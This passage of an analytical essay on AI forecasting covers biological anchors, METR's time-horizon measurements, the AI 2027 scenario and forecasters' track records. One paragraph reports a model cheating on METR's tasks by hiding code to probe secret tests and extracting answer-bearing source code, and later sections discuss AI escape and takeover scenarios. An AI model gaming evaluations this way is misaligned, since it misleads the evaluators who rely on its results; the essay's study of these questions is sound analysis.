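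A worked example shows how much this uncertainty matters. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, which left it a factor of 10¹¹ short of the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing that gap takes

years = 11 / log₁₀(g)

| Assumption | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2040 |
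| Cotra's compute, measured algorithms | 2.8× | 3× | 8.3× | 2032 |
| Both as measured in the 2025 review | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 2031 |
| Epoch AI's newest figure for compute | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2029 |
| The same, with faster algorithms | 5× | 10× | 50× | 2026 |
| The same, with MIRI's figure | 5× | 60× | 300× | 2024 |

Correcting only the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by eight years, and correcting compute as well brings it forward by just one more. (The date in the first row is earlier than Cotra's median because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to larger anchors.) According to the last two rows, the anchor should already have been reached, but the world economy has not been transformed. Either those rates are too high for this purpose or the anchor is too low, and the calculation can't show which.

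If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor, which counts against that anchor, the smallest of the set, but only about a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor.

### Is algorithmic progress one number?

Forecasts that multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency treat the two as independent, assuming that a better method saves the same fraction of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, disputes this. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper argues that most of the apparent progress in pretraining came from a handful of methods whose advantage grows with scale.

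Forethought gives the example of a new method that is worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows smoothly in between, it follows a power law:

gain ∝ C^0.27

Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 1.9. A company that expands its training runs fivefold a year would see its efficiency improve by about 54% a year from this one method, without discovering anything new. An analyst comparing old models with new ones would count that improvement as algorithmic progress.

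This need not make a forecast wrong if compute keeps growing as before, since the combined trend would continue either way. It matters a great deal if compute growth slows. A forecast that halves the table's compute growth but keeps algorithmic progress at threefold will give too early a date, because part of that threefold gain came from compute. Small experiments lead to the opposite error, since they can miss most of a method's benefit at full scale.

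Holding the scale fixed is one way to separate the two effects. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the speedrun as a test case for algorithmic progress, but notes that it misses gains that depend on scale and that some entries exploit quirks of the benchmark.

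### Does the brain constrain the date at all?

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method in 2021, in a dispute recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Others had tried the same approach before, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky objected that brains and artificial systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. He also expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, and it would be odd to describe that advance as a more efficient use of the engines of 1900. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one sooner.

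Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's review that no such break has come and that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends. He added that dropping the strangest anchors barely changes the model's result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He granted that Yudkowsky's overall argument for a date before 2050 had held up well.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with Yudkowsky. It argues that an estimate made by multiplying five numbers, each off by about a factor of two, will typically be off by a factor of four or five, which is often good enough if every number has some connection to the truth. But more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. The post argues that including such a number gives readers reason to distrust the others. It also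 treats reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they altered how ability grows with compute. A commenter thought this was overstated, because running a model for long stretches of thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

Yudkowsky's argument about the anchors themselves is more convincing, but the anchors matter less the faster effective compute grows. At Cotra's 3.6-fold a year, crossing the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes 23 years. At 15-fold a year it takes 11, and crossing the gap between the medium and long horizons takes only two. Brain comparisons then do little to determine the date, which depends on how long the growth lasts and whether training on this scale is enough at all. Karnofsky defended the report as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. He argued that if even crude, expensive training would be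 affordable by mid-century, a cleverer method could well succeed earlier. The bound holds only if computing power is the main obstacle, and he acknowledged that developers might not find a way to give a model enough practice at tasks such as research.

It is also too early to say that Cotra's forecast has failed, because transformative AI, as she defines it, has not arrived. Alexander and his critic both judge the forecast mainly against what forecasters now expect. Her median of 2050 could still prove right, although few forecasters who expect current methods to succeed would now choose it.

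Later forecasters still use effective compute but have replaced her anchors. The AI Futures Model, revised in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses the length of the tasks that models can already complete to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding.

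## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

The AI Futures Model uses task lengths from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures an AI model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Ordinary test scores are hard to compare over many years because models soon get nearly everything right on an old test and developers move on to a new one. Measuring tasks by human time puts models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of late 2026 on a single scale, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend.

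### How METR measures a time horizon

METR published the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe it in detail. It has five steps:

1. Collect tasks that a program can score. The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they took people between one second and 30 hours.
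2. Time skilled people on them. Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.
3. Run each model on each task about eight times, with tools, and count every attempt as a success or a failure.
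4. Fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and read off the task length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.
5. Plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. A 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

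The curve in the fourth step is a logistic one, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the model's 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

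METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The same curve, taken literally, would put it at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The curve fits badly at that end, so this only roughly indicates how much the choice of 50% matters.

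Horizons grew partly because models became better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, on tasks that were generally harder.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between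 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task also has to be one piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could split the problems between them. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier problems.

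METR times people who are as new to the task as a freelancer or someone in the first week of a job. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced insider between half an hour and an hour and a half. The models' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times and were worse than predictions based on the maintainers' times.

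Most jobs also involve other people, vague goals and results that no program can score. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. This is moderately good evidence that the trend extends beyond the cleanest problems, although even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

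### Seven months, then about four

From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days), a 3.4-fold increase a year. Extending the trend, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. OpenAI's o3, the newest model they tested, was well above this trend.

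In January 2026 METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old results for models from before 2023. For models released since 2023 the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. Some of this apparent acceleration came from measuring the same models again on the new tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

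| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the pace that Cotra, who had joined METR, had forecast. In mid-January, she recalled on Planned Obsolescence, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, half her median. She did not take that figure literally, though, because its interval runs from the estimate for Opus 4.5 to more than 12 times that.

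The suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, and Time Horizon 1.1 had none longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, so its position on the graph gives little indication of how far past 16 hours it could go.

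Cheating made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may penalise it on tasks it could have solved without cheating.

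### The suite of November 2026

METR released a new suite of tasks on 20 November in the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks are far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended.

The exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is about the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026. Faisal also reports that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase a year.

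A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between METR's January figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This supports the view that growth has been much faster than in 2019 to 2025, but doesn't indicate that it accelerated further during 2026. As a rough check, the increase from o3's two hours in April 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 is 4.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 4.4 months, which is similar, although the two figures come from different task suites.

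The report's other main result came from tasks that need judgment. Much of AI research consists of deciding what to study and whether an argument is good. No program can check these decisions, so reinforcement learning helps less with them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this kind that METR included.

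In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These judgments are hard to reconcile, but possibly a design can meet a minimum standard without being something METR would want to run. Usefulness to METR's staff is a demanding standard because they design evaluations for a living, but it is a fair one for judging whether AI could replace them.

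In the other test, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR had already been moving towards such material. Its September test of Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, including a lower-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a task based on a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR 2026).

The judgment tests do not produce a doubling time. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but nobody knows how large that step was or how many more remain. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and work its employees assign. Naam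 (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's graph.

### From one week to one year

Suppose the best 50% horizon in November 2026 is a working week of 40 hours, and take a working year as 2,000 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6

The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

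| Doubling time | One-month horizon (167 hours) | One-year horizon | One-year horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | end of July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 | July 2031 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs 2.3 more doublings to reach the same length. Even if growth slowed to its old rate immediately, the one-month horizon would arrive a few months before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave.

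These dates assume that the trend continues to tasks far longer than any METR has used, and testing this directly would be very expensive. Timing four people on one year-long task would take 8,000 hours, over three times as much as all the timing in the original study. Future task suites will probably have to rely on estimates of how long the longest tasks take. It is also unclear what a one-year horizon would mean in practice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI 2027 and AI Futures Model forecasters write that they don't know which horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

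### Whether each doubling is an equal step

A straight line on METR's graph means steady progress only if each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of this relationship from the data. Their main model infers each task's difficulty from which AIs solve it and how often, then fits a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human completion time. Psychologists use similar methods to place exam questions and students on one scale. The new model also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than METR's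 method did.

Researchers found that task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. For an AI, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the lower end of this flat stretch in 2023, so some of the rapid growth in horizons over the next year or two may have required less improvement than it appears to on the graph.

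This matters less for current forecasts, because the best models' horizons passed 30 minutes long ago and the relation is close to a straight line above that. But few tasks in the data are very long, so nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a week and a year. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the pattern over time comes from the data.

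Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. He therefore thinks we can't say whether capability itself is growing exponentially, slowing down or taking a large leap. This seems right about capability in general, but a forecaster predicting only when AIs will complete month-long programming tasks does not need equal units. The objection is much more serious for someone who infers from the shape of the curve how fast intelligence is growing.

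### Errors in the level and in the doubling time

In March 2026 METR published a note on how its modelling choices affect its horizon estimates. It had just fixed a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of these horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

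The fitting can behave oddly, with better results producing a shorter horizon. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the occasional failures on these easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so the curve dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

The choice of curve matters less where the suite has plenty of data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a set of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The study still treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, and as dependent on the people chosen for comparison and the kind of task.

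Human times are noisy as well. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Guesses are most common for the longest tasks, where accuracy matters most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, since an extreme value in noisy data is often partly due to error. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

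Ignoring people who failed biases horizons in the other direction. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. More generally, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

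The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, which moves the line on a logarithmic graph up or down without changing its slope. An error by a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the July 2028 date for a one-year horizon by a little over four months. The choice between doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months shifts that date by 19 months.

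An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data cannot test. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons are growing faster than the graph indicates. Overestimating the times for the longest tasks would instead make growth look faster than it is. Such errors could matter, because changing the tasks between METR's first two suites altered the recent doubling time by about a fifth.

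### Training for the test

Growth in horizons could also overstate progress if companies train models on METR's tasks or very similar ones. METR can partly check for this because it keeps about 85% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 private. Most models' 50% horizons change by 5 to 10% when METR leaves out the public tasks. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven.

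Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of eight-hour research engineering problems. On one, training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The scores looked legitimate to METR, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at problems where the goal is to make something run faster or score higher. METR attributes the difference to the small number of long tasks, which allows a handful of them to change a model's horizon substantially. That is plausible, and it makes a single model's horizon less trustworthy whether or not anyone trained for the test.

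Even when METR keeps its tasks private, a company can train a model on thousands of other programming problems that are scored automatically. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have deliberately targeted. Models trained this way do become better at programming, so the horizons reflect a real gain in ability. But the 3.6-month doubling time may apply mainly to this kind of work, and METR's tests of judgment have too short a history to give a rate for anything else.

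## What trend lines can and cannot show about danger

Anyone who argues from a graph like METR's to the conclusion that AI will become able to overpower people relies on four claims:

1. The trend is real, and does not come from the way someone chose or scored the tests.
2. It will continue for long enough.
3. The quantity on the graph tracks general ability.
4. General ability at the level the line reaches includes the dangerous abilities.

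There is good evidence that the trends are real. METR's doubling time barely changes under other reasonable ways of analysing the data. Whether the trends will continue is a question for forecasters, whose track record can now be checked. It is less clear that the graphs measure general ability. Models have improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, but they still do poorly at work that needs judgment. A trend line also does not show at what point dangerous abilities begin. That has to come from direct tests of skills such as hacking and deception, or from arguments like Karnofsky's about the number of AI copies.

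A hypothetical reader who is 90% sure of each of the first three claims, given the ones before it, and 50% sure of the last should give the whole inference a probability of 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36%. Certainty that the trend is real would raise this only to about 41%, while certainty about the dangerous abilities would double it to 73%. The other 64% is not the probability that AI is safe, because a model might become dangerous through a few narrow skills well before its general ability reached the expected level.

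### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth curves

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this on LessWrong in late 2021, and much of the discussion concerned GPT-3. One commenter had plotted scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the existing trend. Gwern replied that nobody could have learned from this graph what GPT-3 would be able to do. He argued that nobody could tell from the error alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful when one at 0.90 is nearly useless. He imagined a forecaster who could extend the trend line but couldn't say at what error a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet.

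Gwern accepted that trends work better in Go, where a player's Elo rating measures what matters, which is winning. But he wrote that we lack any "take-over-the-world-ELO". Yudkowsky agreed, and said he cared about smooth curves only where they had a known relation to questions like Gwern's. Moravec had correctly forecast when a $10 million supercomputer would have roughly the computing power of a brain, but nobody could use this to predict when AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought we would have to watch AI develop on a few other planets to learn where the important thresholds lie.

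Christiano was willing to use smooth trends to forecast the jobs AI does, what people pay for it and its scores on existing benchmarks. If those were the wrong measures, he wanted Yudkowsky to propose others, though he doubted that Yudkowsky could forecast anything quantitative. Another commenter challenged Yudkowsky to name a sudden jump in advance and bet on it. Yudkowsky admitted that the milestones he cared about were hard to define beforehand, and so hard to bet on.

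Christiano had the better method for the quantities he listed. But extrapolating Elo ratings can forecast when a program will beat the Go champion only because the champion also has a rating, and nobody knows what score would mean an AI could take over the world. Time horizons, which METR introduced later, are closer to measuring useful work than prediction error is, but nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to defeat a government.

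Someone can expect AI progress to be smooth and still expect it to be fast or dangerous. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

### AI 2027 and its curve

Kokotajlo, who already had a good reputation as a forecaster, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 as reading like a garbled but basically reasonable history. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells a story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a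 note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Behind the story was a forecast of the "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve that grows faster than an exponential, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

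4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. The table compares it with a steady doubling time, leaving out any speed-up from AI helping with research and counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

| 80% horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
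| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

The two main forecasters chose 1.5 months and 10 years as the horizon a superhuman coder would need. On the faster curve, this disagreement moves the date by only eight months, so the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

In the best-known criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% figure as exact. titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few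 months.

Kokotajlo's team expected acceleration partly because going from week-long to year-long tasks might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this because models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Cotra made a stronger case for acceleration in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She argued that most projects that take many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle a project of any size, with some copies managing the work of others. She didn't expect this to work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

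Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027. The criticism of the curve is convincing, but it doesn't show that the date was wrong, only that the curve gives little reason to believe it.

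### Later dates, then earlier ones

By the start of 2026 the team had a new forecasting model and a new milestone, the "automated coder". This is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New AI models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

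In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* conceded that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. It preferred to replace time horizons with a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the estimate to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers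 without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Their methods give median dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match the new estimate. This step is questionable because the old model gave that estimate a probability of less than 4%, so the estimate is evidence against the model as well as for its fastest runs. Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that they could not firmly establish why.

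Even if the speed-up is as large as estimated, it may not extend to other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's estimate concerns only AI research. The estimate therefore gives no reason to doubt that AI will stall in other fields because data there is hard to collect. Mowshowitz also gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 slightly less than even odds.

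Other forecasters have revised their dates in the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) found that they generally chose earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026. Some of this is a sensible response to shared evidence. But a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date at the next revision should choose it now, and repeated swings in both directions suggest that people give the latest models too much weight.

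### How forecasters have done

Over the 18 months to October 2026, nearly everyone underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened:

| Forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
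| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027 team | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

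The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

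The AI 2027 team predicted faster progress than occurred, though their predictions were closer than most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. In February they estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. In November they put it five months ahead of the scenario. Because this estimate changed so much in nine months, it is a weak basis for choosing between forecasts of 2027 and 2029.

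Forecasters can also overcorrect for past errors. Cotra concluded from Opus 4.6 that her January forecast was too low, and guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. The figure reported in November was about a working week, less than half her corrected guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Many experts still expect AGI to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for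 the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The same panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one of three hours and six minutes. This is a good reason to expect the panel's AGI date to be too late as well, but it doesn't show by how much. The panel's definition of AGI covers every office occupation, so a panellist could have been badly wrong about programming and still be right that some other profession will take decades.

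### Whether a good record carries over to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panellists who were most accurate on benchmarks and examine their beliefs about other topics. This is worth doing, but someone who simply expected AI to progress quickly would have done well on nearly all the results in Todd's table, so together they amount to only a few independent tests of judgment.

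Forecasting skill on one kind of question may also not carry over to another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and asks how much worse they do on unusual ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. The same doubt applies to human forecasters. A forecast of catastrophe depends on a chain of these conditional questions about systems that don't exist yet, and no one could score a forecast of human extinction that came true.

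Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 felt more speculative to him than his 2021 essay had at the time. The essay was about fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities, whereas AI 2027 covers about two years of such growth and then an intelligence explosion. The predictions that he and Lifland have been able to grade are mostly about the ordinary growth. Their success with those predictions supports their judgment about the pace of progress, but it is little evidence of whether AIs would try to take over or succeed.

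The slower forecasters' record has a similar limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Their mistakes about speed don't refute that view, unless the view depends on having decades to prepare.

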